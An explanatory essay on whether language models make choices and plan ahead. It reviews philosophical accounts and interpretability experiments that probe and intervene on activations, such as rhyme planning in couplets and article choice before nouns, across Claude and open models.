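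A language model could count as an "agent" for the same reason, even if it had no representation of what it will write later. Calling it a "device" or a "next-token predictor" doesn't settle whether it plans.

### From the night light to the language model

People say a night light "decided" to turn on, even though it has no options to consider, so the fact that they also say this of Claude is weak evidence that Claude considers any. It is still some evidence, because the verb fits the night light in only one narrow situation, and a system that it fits across thousands of varied situations is more likely to have a complex internal mechanism.

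The fact that a language model is a mechanism, like the night light, doesn't show that its choices are shorthand, although this is the stronger argument for that view. We know the night light doesn't choose because we have looked at its circuit and found no second option, not because a complete mechanical explanation exists. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from the physics of particles, without ever thinking of him as wanting to buy shares. If a complete physical explanation ruled out choice, the stockbroker would never have chosen anything either. Some philosophers would accept that, but their argument is about choice in general and gives no special reason to doubt language models.

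A language model's scale doesn't prove that it makes choices. A corridor with a thousand night lights contains a thousand comparators, but no more choice than a single night light. McCarthy points out that it is harder to ascribe beliefs to cars than to thermostats, even though cars are more complex.

Cautious language can't settle the question either. *Not a Goal. A Goal-like behavior* recommends saying that a language model shows "goal-like" or "deception-like" behaviour. A commenter asked when it would be right to drop the suffix, since nobody says a bomb showed explosion-like behaviour. The author replied that one may drop it once the system is proven capable of the mechanism that the plain word names. Applying this test to "choose" requires some account of what that mechanism would be.

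### What could be added to the night light

We can get such an account by adding to the night light until "it chose" describes something in the circuit. There are five natural additions.

1. Feedback. The designer removes the shield and fits a dimmer that raises the brightness until the photoresistor reaches a target reading. As the bulb ages, the device makes up for the lost light.

2. A stored model of the surroundings. The device gets a clock, a table of sunset times and a record of how bright each setting makes the room. If the sensor reads 4.55 volts at noon, the lamp stays off, because a hand over the sensor is more likely than nightfall. At midnight the same reading turns the lamp on.

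3. Represented alternatives. Before it acts, the device works out what each setting would do. Off gives no light and uses no power, dim gives 5 lux (a unit of illumination) for 1 watt, and full gives 20 lux for 4 watts. At most one of these outcomes will happen, but all three are in its memory.

4. Comparison. The device gives each setting 10 points if it provides the 4 lux that someone needs to see the stairs, and takes off one point per watt. Off scores 0, dim 9 and full 6, so it selects dim. If the owner changes the goal to reading, which needs 15 lux, dim drops to −1 and the device selects full.

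5. Revision. The dim setting turns out to give only 2 lux. The device corrects its stored figure, compares the settings again and selects full for the stairs as well.

A device that compares options comes close to McCarthy's definition of a deliberate action, which is an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different. Even the original night light meets this definition on a generous reading, because raising its 2.5-volt threshold makes the lamp come on later. But it has no set of options for the threshold to select between. On a reasonably strict functional reading, "choose" therefore requires at least that a system represent alternatives and that a comparison between them determine its output. Planning also requires a model of what would follow from each option, and usually options that extend over several steps.

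A system can have some of these abilities without the others, and they don't have to develop in this order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue searched through possible moves and compared them, but it didn't need to sense a room. The thermostat has feedback and none of the other four. Revision is hard to recognise from outside, as a story about digger wasps on If Anyone Builds It illustrates. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check for problems. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket away during the check, the wasp dragged it back and checked again, up to forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped checking after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. She may have learned from the failures, or she may have been following a fixed rule that was slightly more flexible.

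With all five additions in place, an engineer could still use the night light's complete circuit diagram to explain every change in the lamp without the word "choose". But the engineer would have to mention the stored options and their scores, and "it chose dim" would be a fair description of what those parts did. Searle could reply that the device still understands nothing about stairs, and on the full reading he would be right that it hasn't chosen.

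A language model has a limited form of feedback, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. This is feedback in Rosenblueth and colleagues' sense only if the model also detects how far the text is from some goal and corrects for the difference. Researchers have to look for the other additions in the model's activations.

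## What would show that a model represents a plan?

In classical artificial intelligence, planning is a search for actions that lead from the present state to a goal. A planning program needs descriptions of the present state and the goal, and a list of possible actions with the conditions and effects of each. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B. A robot arm can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The program returns a plan to move C to the table and then move A onto B. The first move isn't part of the goal, and the program includes it only because it makes the second move possible.

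In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a commitment that settles what to do and constrains later deliberation. For example, if Maria decides on Monday to take Friday's train to Boston, she normally stops weighing whether to go, though she may reconsider if the line closes. She works out how to get to the station, and she turns down a dinner at home on Friday because it conflicts with the trip.

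A system can search for a plan without committing to one, or the reverse. A chess program that starts a new search before every move and forgets the result has no commitments. A tourist who adopts a friend's itinerary is committed to a plan without having searched for one.

Researchers can test several parts of both accounts in a network. They can look for an activation pattern that represents a later outcome, change it, and see whether the outcome and the steps towards it also change. They can also look for rival outcomes, intermediate goals, and signs that a selection resists small disturbances. It is harder to see how they could test the normative part of Bratman's account, which holds that a person who intends two things that can't both happen is making a mistake. An experiment might show that a network avoids such conflicts without showing that it would be irrational if it didn't.

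Most planning experiments on language models study planning that happens in the activations and doesn't appear in the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls this latent planning, and *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls it implicit planning. In both papers, the goal is usually a later word, and the steps are the words before it.

### Reading a later word from the activations

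The weakest evidence of a plan is that someone can read a later word from the activations before the model writes it. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-J-6B, an early open model. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". To test whether the activations at "in", from which the model predicts "New", also contain information about "York" and "City", they copied the activations from one layer at "in" into an unrelated prompt and checked what the model predicted next. The method worked best with an artificial prompt that they had optimised to bring out what the copied activations contained.

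At the best layers, this method recovered later tokens with slightly more than 48% accuracy, compared with about 20% for a baseline that guesses each token from the one before it. The model also received the words in between, which made prediction easier. For example, it already had "New" when it predicted "York". Pal and colleagues did not call their result planning.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict properties of the whole response. One probe predicted which of four animals the model would choose as a character in a story. Another predicted which answer the model would give to a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning. Others predicted how long the response would be, or whether the model would get a difficult question right.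 The probes did better than chance, including on prompts from a different dataset. Dong and colleagues conclude that a model exhibits "response planning" whenever a probe succeeds in this way.

A probe that predicts a feature of a model's later output does not by itself show that the model represents a plan. A probe might predict that a model will get a question wrong because hard questions look different from easy ones, but this would not show that the model was planning to make a mistake. Similarly, a probe might predict the length of a response from the type of request, because a request for an essay usually gets a longer response than a request for the capital of France, whether or not the model has settled on a length in advance.

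Hanna and Ameisen give a simpler counterexample, a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose it has just printed 4. Its activations represent 4, because the model needs to add 2 to get the next number. A probe could learn to predict the number four steps later by adding 8 to get 12. It would be right every time, and it could also predict the hundredth number. But the model only needs a rule for getting from one number to the next, so it doesn't need to represent 12 until it has printed 10. The probe calculates the later number itself.

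A probe can therefore succeed simply because the future is predictable from the present. It can also pick up information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen add that most earlier work looked for evidence of a goal but not of reasoning towards it.

### Changing the later word

An intervention can show whether the model uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen define *forward planning* as having a representation of a later word that causes the model to produce that word, with at least one other token in between. Researchers can test for it by removing or replacing the representation and letting the model continue.

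One of their examples is "The capital of Texas is Austin". When a model reads "Texas", it may already represent "Austin", although the next word is "is". If researchers remove that representation at "Texas" and the model then fails to write "Austin", the representation helped produce the word, and the model meets the condition for forward planning.

The information that Dong and colleagues found mostly fails this test. Hanna and Ameisen repeated their animal experiment and got similar probe results on Llama-3 8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used. They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and copied the activations at the end of one prompt to the end of the other. If those activations had determined the animal, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the animal stayed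 the same. The result isn't conclusive, because the model could have worked out the original animal again from the rest of the prompt, which was unchanged.

The counting model shows how this test can also suggest a plan where there is none. Suppose a probe can read "12" from the pattern for 4, and researchers mistake that pattern for a plan to print 12. When they replace it with the pattern for 10, the model prints 12, 14, 16 and 18. The fourth number has changed from 12 to 18, so they think they have altered a plan. They could catch the mistake by making the same replacement but forcing the model to print 6, 8 and 10 as before. The next number would then be 12 again, because the replacement affected it only through the numbers in between. By contrast, a stored rhyme word should still affect the end of a line when researchers keep the words in between the same.

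The position of the intervention also matters. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", and researchers replace the activations at that word with those from a line ending in "day". If the second line now ends in "way", the swap may simply have had the same effect as changing "fright" to "day" in the text. Changing the rhyme by intervening at the line break, after the rhyme word, is better evidence of preparation, though the activations there might contain little more than a copy of that word.

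### Changing the words in between

In the Texas example, the model can predict "is" from grammar alone. If researchers replaced "Austin" with "Houston", the model might write "The capital of Texas is Houston", but "is" would not change. Hanna and Ameisen count a case as latent planning only if the representation of the later word also shapes the words before it so that they lead to that word. They call this *backward planning*. The Texas example would qualify only if the "Austin" representation caused the model to write "is", and they consider that unlikely.

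A model might continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". This is planning on a very small scale because, unlike in the Texas example, the next word depends on the one after it. If researchers replaced a representation of "accountant" with one of "banker", "an" should change to "a".

In longer passages, a change in the words leading up to the supposedly planned word isn't enough to show a plan, because any strong enough intervention will change them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) draws no conclusion when an intervention turns the output into nonsense, since the later word might have disappeared along with everything else.

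Maar and colleagues also test whether the earlier words in a line make its rhyme more likely. Suppose a model has written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" as the second line of a couplet. They delete the first line and the last word, and have the model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". Nothing in the prompt now indicates that the line should rhyme. If the model still produces words that rhyme with "trick" more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes, then the earlier words make that rhyme more likely.

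On its own, this could be a side effect of the topic. A first line about a carrot makes a second line about hunger likely, and hunger makes "rabbit" likely, even if the model doesn't represent "rabbit" until the last moment. So the check needs to be combined with an intervention. Maar and colleagues also add a pattern for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, then test whether the words the model writes before the rhyme now favour the new one.

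A model could also have a plan and still fail the test for backward planning. The words "He woke up in the middle of the" lead equally well to "night" and "fight", so if researchers switched a planned "night" to "fight", the rest of the line might not change. Retrieval of a stored fact explains everything in the Texas sentence, but that doesn't prove the model has no plan.

### Four definitions compared

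*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes what a probe can read from what the model uses. A place in the network contains a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme word there substantially better than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from another poem can redirect the output towards a different rhyme.

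Nainani and colleagues translate a single feature into the model's vocabulary and check whether a later word is among the top candidates. They then suppress the feature. They count the model as planning only if the next word changes, at least one other word before the later word changes, and the later word disappears. They call it improvisation if the feature matters only just before the later word appears. If the later word is already in the prompt, they class the case as "can't say", because the model might only be looking back at it.

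The table applies the four definitions to the two short examples. Ma and Rui state their definition for rhymes, so their row extends it to other sentences. That row also uses the stricter of their two terms.

| Definition | What it requires | "The capital of Texas is Austin" | "… is an accountant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for a later word changes the next word and at least one more on the way, and removes the later word | Excluded | Excluded if read to the letter, because nothing comes between "an" and "accountant" |
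| Maar and colleagues | The model represents a later word, or a property of it such as its rhyme, and uses this to generate the words in between | Forward planning only | Counted |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of a later word causes that word and makes the preceding words suit it | Probably excluded | Counted |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activations at one place redirects the output towards a different outcome | Counted | Counted |

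The definitions also give different results for longer examples. Suppose a model carries the rhyme sound to the line break, writes most of the second line without using it, and picks a rhyming word at the end. Ma and Rui would count the line break as an active planning site if the final choice depended on what was stored there. Maar and colleagues would call this forward planning without backward planning, and Hanna and Ameisen would not call it latent planning. Researchers can therefore give different answers to "does this model plan?" while agreeing about everything that happens inside it. This may partly explain why Maar and colleagues report planning in models with only a billion parameters, while Nainani and colleagues find that a model twice that size improvises its rhyme.

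The definitions also differ on whether a failed plan counts. Maar and colleagues define planning separately from successful planning, so a model that prepares for "rabbit" but writes something else can still have planned. Hanna and Ameisen, and Nainani and colleagues, both tie planning to a word that the model actually produces. That makes experiments easier to score, but it doesn't fit the ordinary idea of a plan very well, since someone who misses a train still had a plan to take it.

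### Information computed for later use

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why activations contain information about later words. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it may help with a later prediction, even though it doesn't help with the present one. This may make the present prediction worse, since each forward pass can do only so much computation. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that help most with the present prediction happen to help with later ones as well.

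To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions could not adjust the computation at earlier ones. They then compared these models with ordinary ones:

myopia gap = lowest error of a myopic model − lowest error of an ordinary model

If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough. To show what a large gap looks like, they invented a task that rewards preparation. At each position n, a small two-layer network receives a random number xₙ and a switch set to 0 or 1. If the switch is 0, the correct output is xₙ. If it is 1, the correct output depends on the ten previous numbers:

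sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The answer at each position never uses the sine of the current number, but any of the next ten answers may. A network can compute one sine at each position in advance and add up ten stored values when the switch is 1. Otherwise, it has to compute all ten sines in a single layer, which is much harder.

In one version, the switch had only a 1% chance of being 1, so the chance that a particular sine would never be needed was 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ordinary network learned to compute the sines anyway. Its error, scaled by how often the sum was needed, was 0.096. The myopic network's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero.

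Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in language. Their results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, mostly supported the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching increased with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. That is still very small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how much today's largest models prepare.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a third way for a feature to appear where it has no immediate use, which they call circuit sharing. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that training strengthens because it helps at one position may also run at others. One of their tasks begins with random tokens and continues with whichever token was most frequent among them. During the random part, tracking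 the most frequent token doesn't help predict the next one. A network might still learn to track it there because the information is useful in the second part, or only because the same parameters track it in the second part, where it helps immediately. Rofin and colleagues could block either route. Their probes detected the feature least reliably when both were blocked, and more reliably when either was restored. So if a model has a feature that doesn't help predict the next token, that may not be because the feature helps predict later ones.

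Pre-caching is neither necessary nor sufficient for planning. In the sine task, the network stores values that may be useful later, but it doesn't represent an outcome or select steps towards one. Backward planning can also develop without pre-caching. A representation of "accountant" helps predict "an", which is the next word, so a myopic model could learn it. A model could therefore have no myopia gap and still satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

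### Alternative plans

None of these tests requires the model to represent more than one outcome, but people often consider several when they plan. To show that a model chooses between plans, researchers would have to find that it represents at least two incompatible outcomes before it starts writing towards either, that it compares them and selects one, and that it switches to another if researchers block the one it selected.

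Finding more than one candidate word at the end of a line is weak evidence of planning, because even a model that never looked ahead might give "rabbit" a probability of 60% and "habit" 30%. The evidence is stronger if the model represents both words at the start of the line, when it could still write towards either. The words must also be alternative endings for the line. "Rabbit" and "carrot" might both be active because the line is going to mention both.

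Researchers can also suppress the leading candidate. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line ended with "a powerful habit". Features for both words had been active before the line began. This shows that the model had an alternative available, but not that it had compared the two words, because the "rabbit" features may simply have been stronger. Similarly, water in a basin with two outlets leaves by the lower one, and if that is plugged, it rises and leaves by the higher one without having compared them.

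A test of whether a model compares options should change the standard and keep the options the same, as when the owner of the enriched night light wanted to read and the device switched from dim to full. Researchers could ask for a sad poem instead of a funny one and see whether the model now chooses "habit" over "rabbit" while both words remain readable in its activations. Even then, "sad" might strengthen "habit" through an association from training, without the model representing how either line would turn out. Researchers could make that explanation less plausible by adding a made-up rule to the prompt that attaches an unfamiliar consequence to each ending, and then swapping the consequences. If the model's choice followed the consequences, it would be reasonable to say that it had compared them.

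Bratman's account also suggests a test for commitment. Researchers could slightly strengthen "habit" at different points. If the model settles on "rabbit" at the line break, strengthening "habit" before the break should sometimes change the ending, but doing so afterwards rarely should. If the ending is equally easy to change at every word, the model is selecting it afresh each time, even if it usually selects the same word.

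Probes are a poor guide to whether a model is still using a plan. When Dong and colleagues probed the model as it wrote stories, they could predict the animal well at the beginning and towards the end, but less well in the middle. They interpret the middle as a phase of more local, word-by-word generation. But the model could still use attention to retrieve a plan stored at the start without copying it forward, and a probe in the middle of the story would then miss it.

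### Sub-goals

A sub-goal is an intermediate state that a system pursues because it leads to the goal, and drops when it no longer does. In the blocks example, getting C off A is a sub-goal. If A is glued to the table, clearing it no longer helps, and the program should leave C where it is. A program with a fixed habit of unstacking every pile would make the same first move as the planner in the original problem, but it would also unstack C when A was glued down. A system should also skip a sub-goal it has already reached. The digger wasp that checked her burrow up to forty times failed a test of this kind.

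A model can plan backward without intermediate sub-goals. A representation of "accountant", for example, can favour "an" directly. Claude's line about the carrot thief, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", might be a more promising example of a sub-goal. Perhaps the representation of "rabbit" led the model to set up a comparison, and the comparison led to "like". To show this, researchers would have to find a pattern that represents the comparison, then show that it depends on the representation of "rabbit" and causes "like". They could then suppress that pattern without changing the representation of "rabbit". If "rabbit" were still the goal, the model should reach it another way, with a line such as "He split it with his neighbour's hungry rabbit". Most research on chains of this kind has used networks that play games, where the steps are easier to define than in prose.

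A system with a distant goal and a system without one can behave in the same way. For example, two robots could each walk one mile north every day. The first has the goal of reaching the North Pole and walks north for that reason. The second just follows a rule to walk that mile, and nothing inside it represents the pole. If they start at the equator and meet no obstacles, both will arrive in about seventeen years. A probe that reads the latitude in either robot's memory could predict its date of arrival.

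Researchers can tell the two robots apart by intervening. If they find where the first robot stores its destination and change it to the South Pole, the robot turns round and drops its sub-goal of travelling a mile north each day. They can't do the same to the second robot because it has no stored destination.

Even the first robot may not have a plan. It might check every morning which open direction brings it closest to the pole, and go that way. It would then have a goal in roughly the sense that a target-seeking torpedo does. On a narrow peninsula pointing north, it would walk to the tip, be forced to turn back, walk south for a day, and return to the tip the next morning. A robot that planned its route on a stored map would turn aside long before the peninsula, while the way north was still open. If researchers then erased the sea from its map, it would go straight on.

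## Does a model plan the rhyme before it writes the line?

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test for planning because the first line fixes the sound of the second line's last word several words before the model writes it. The model could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and then find a word that fits, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it.

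### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team had expected the model to improvise, with "rabbit" selected only at the end of the line because some features promoted words that rhyme with "grab it" and others promoted words that make sense after a carrot.

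The researchers traced "rabbit" back through the substitute network to the features that had contributed to it. An important group of these features was active at the line break, before the second line began. Features at "it" activated features for the sound of the rhyme, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn activated features at the end of the second line that made the model write "rabbit".

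The trace describes the substitute network, so the team then intervened in Claude itself. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break produced the "habit" ending described in the previous section. When they suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, Claude switched to "green", although it doesn't rhyme.

The second intervention changed the last word only when applied at the line break, not at other tokens. This is expected for the suppression, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break. The addition of "green" is more informative, because if Claude chose the rhyme at the end of the line, adding "green" near the end should have worked at least as well as adding it at the line break. This looks like the commitment described in the previous section, where an ending is easy to change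 before the model settles on it and hard to change afterwards. But Claude may read this kind of information only from the line break, in which case a feature added anywhere else would have no effect, whether or not Claude had settled on an ending.

To find out whether "rabbit" also shaped the rest of the line, the team traced the computation behind the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break contributed to it through features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains neither "rabbit" nor a comparison. Both results show backward planning, in which the planned rhyme affects the words leading up to it.

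Lindsey and colleagues then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both new lines are grammatical and lead naturally to their last word. One line that the team published as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature seems to represent some of the word's meaning and not just make the word itself more likely.

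### How often does Claude do this?

The 70% figure measures how often an outside intervention worked, not how often Claude plans without one. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated, which is a better guide to Claude's normal planning. In the other half, Claude may have improvised, or the substitute network may have lacked features for the words Claude was planning. Suppressing a word that Claude had represented by itself is also better evidence of its normal behaviour than adding a word it had not, because the researchers supplied the added word.

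The method, called circuit tracing, also has limited coverage. Even on the quarter or so of prompts where it gave satisfying insight, it captured only a small part of the computation. It takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so a trace can show that information from the line break reached the end of the line, but not why the model attended to the line break. Anthropic (2025) adds in a summary post that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, which limits how many poems anyone can study this way. Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

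Some readers of Anthropic's post were surprised mainly that the team hadn't expected the result. One commenter thought models since GPT-2 must have been looking at least a few tokens ahead, because they rhymed so well. A researcher replied that the team hadn't doubted that models plan in general, but that planning hadn't been the obvious explanation for how they write poetry. The guess in another reply was that models plan like this in many everyday contexts, such as when they choose "an" before "astronomer".

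### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested this kind of case in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". All five got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, which means little because "a" is much more common. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

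They then looked for features representing "accountant" at the word "is", and found them even in models that often wrote the wrong article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely in cases that a model had got right, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases that a model had got wrong. Boosting random features didn't help. Where the correct article was "a", switching off or boosting the noun's features had little effect, presumably because a model can write the more common article without preparing for anything.

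A simpler explanation is that the pattern for "accountant" might happen to resemble the one that produces "an", and so raise its probability directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all other features fixed to isolate the direct effect, which turned out to be much weaker. Much of the influence must therefore pass through other features, including some that promote articles. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. That is much less plausible for another of their prompts, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" because the next word will be "1". Models smaller than 14B parameters could work out the upcoming number but fail to use it when choosing the verb, and so write "there are 1 dog".

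Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 open models they tested. They asked the models questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and changed the activations at the question mark to favour the other noun. The models then tended to change the article ("an" or "a") as well as the answer.

These results are good evidence that open models can plan backward, but only over one word. A couplet requires planning further ahead.

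### Rhyming in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had each Qwen-3 model write the second. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting matching vowels. The researchers then suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added those for a different sound. After this intervention, the larger models rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time. Since they rhymed only about 60% of the time without it, this is fairly strong evidence of forward planning.

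The intervention also changed the words in between, and Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the changed words suited the new rhyme better. They removed the last word from both the original second line and the line written under the intervention, then had the model complete each while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the new line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from the new line than from the original. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both. When they gave the model the new line without intervening, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the new line evidently hadn't committed it to the new ending.

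Their traces suggest why. In one example, the 14B model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There was little sign of planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line and bring the "-ayed" sound forward, which led to "laid". A person could write a couplet in a similar way, by composing most of a line and then looking back to check what it has to rhyme with.

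In some couplets, however, the larger models had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that became active early enough to produce "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added such features to a model writing ordinary stories, it sometimes produced whole phrases that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, so the 14B model may occasionally plan a phrase but rarely plans a line.

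### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight". For each pair of families, they averaged the model's activations at the ends of each family's lines and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to the activations on a new line should push the model from one rhyme towards the other. They tested this on models with 1B to 32B parameters.

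In most of the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without interference. For example, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning with the check described in the previous section, in which a model completes a line without seeing the line's original last word or the first line of the couplet. All 23 models restored the original rhyme family more often than chance. When given lines written under steering, the models chose the new rhyme family about as often as they chose the original family when given normal lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, though weaker in smaller models.

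The strength of this evidence depends on where the researchers intervened. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but, as the previous section explained, this may just change the rhyme word in the prompt. The result for the earlier words is harder to dismiss, but lines that end in "-ight" probably mention light and darkness more often than lines that end in "-ing", so the average difference could carry some of that topic as well as the sound. The earlier words might then lead to "light" only because of the topic.

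Steering at the line break itself, as in the Claude experiment, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

### Information that models store but don't use

Ma and Rui examined the line break more closely in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70B parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe at the first word of the new line. The rhyme word was eight tokens away on average. In ordinary prose, probes predicting a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token was, so the models seem to encode this information specifically for verse.

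They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at every layer produced the other poem's rhyme 67% of the time. In the other 13 models, the rate was at most 7%. But replacing the activations at the last word of the first line produced the other rhyme 76% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 75% in Llama-3.1-70B. These models kept using information from the rhyme word and made little use of what was stored at the line break.

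Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme word in its early layers and on the line break from around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, components that select and copy information from earlier positions. Changing what these five heads copied to the line break produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing everything at the best single layer (63%).

The test used only five pairs of poems. It measured whether the ending had the new sound, so it doesn't show whether the stored information was a particular word, like "rabbit" in Claude, or only the sound the line had to end with. Ma and Rui also didn't test whether the words leading up to the ending had become better suited to the new rhyme. Gemma-3-27B has an active planning site by their definition, but their experiment alone doesn't establish backward planning.

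### Very small models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their criteria for planning. The features that favoured "habit" mattered only immediately before the word appeared. Some responded to sounds such as "et", and others to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab". This resembles the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

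The same model sometimes met the criteria when it wrote computer programs. Of 60 short programming problems that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues classed 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation and 36 as neither. In one problem, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as item 1. A feature for "1" was active while the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote "1", and failed the test.

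In another problem, the model used the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Suppressing a feature for "2" before the first bracket made the model switch to a different, incorrect method. This is less clearly a plan, since the model may have been retrieving a familiar formula as a unit. Nainani and colleagues also acknowledge that some features passed their test even though only one of the ten tokens each promoted was related to the later output.

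The researchers compared this model, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, with the version before that training. The earlier version solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the formula problem, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, which was a wrong continuation. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. They infer that instruction training improves planning but doesn't create it.

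The most recent study gives the weakest support for planning in small models. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with between 0.6B and 2.6B parameters. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, adding a feature for a different rhyme changed the prediction only if it was added at or next to the last token of the prompt, and had no effect at the line break. Even at the end of the prompt, it changed the prediction enough to alter the text in only two of the seven combinations of model, features and rhyme.

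In a further test, the models had to write the whole line, as Claude had. In one version, Jacopin added a feature for "around" at the line break, and Gemma 2 2B began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 attempts. The rhyme at the end did not change. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymed with "about" in the line before.

Features might be the wrong tool for finding a plan, so Jacopin also ran a test without them. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word, and copied all the activations at the line break from one to the other. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. The activations differed between the two poems, so the line break held information about the rhyme word, but the model didn't use it to select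 the ending. Ma and Rui had found the same in most of their larger models.

Jacopin's earlier work shows how easy it is to claim more about planning than the evidence supports. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that Claude's "planning site" also existed in two small open models. A correction in July explained that the site in those models was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, and that the line break had no effect. A model that selects its rhyme at that point might not be planning.

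### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Did the rhyme word change? | Did the earlier words suit the new ending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words at the line break | Yes, in 70% of cases when they added a word | Yes, in the published examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line | Yes, about 40% of the time in the larger models | Hardly |
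| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Average activations at the last word or the line break | Yes, in most models about as often as they normally rhymed | Yes, more than chance |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | All activations at one position | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for a later word | Only just before the word | No |
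| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Features, or all activations, at the line break | No | No, though the first word often changed |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger than Gemma-2-2B, so it would be unsurprising if one planned a line and the other didn't. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9B responds to steering at the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Something about the design or training of the Gemma models may matter, but nobody has identified it.

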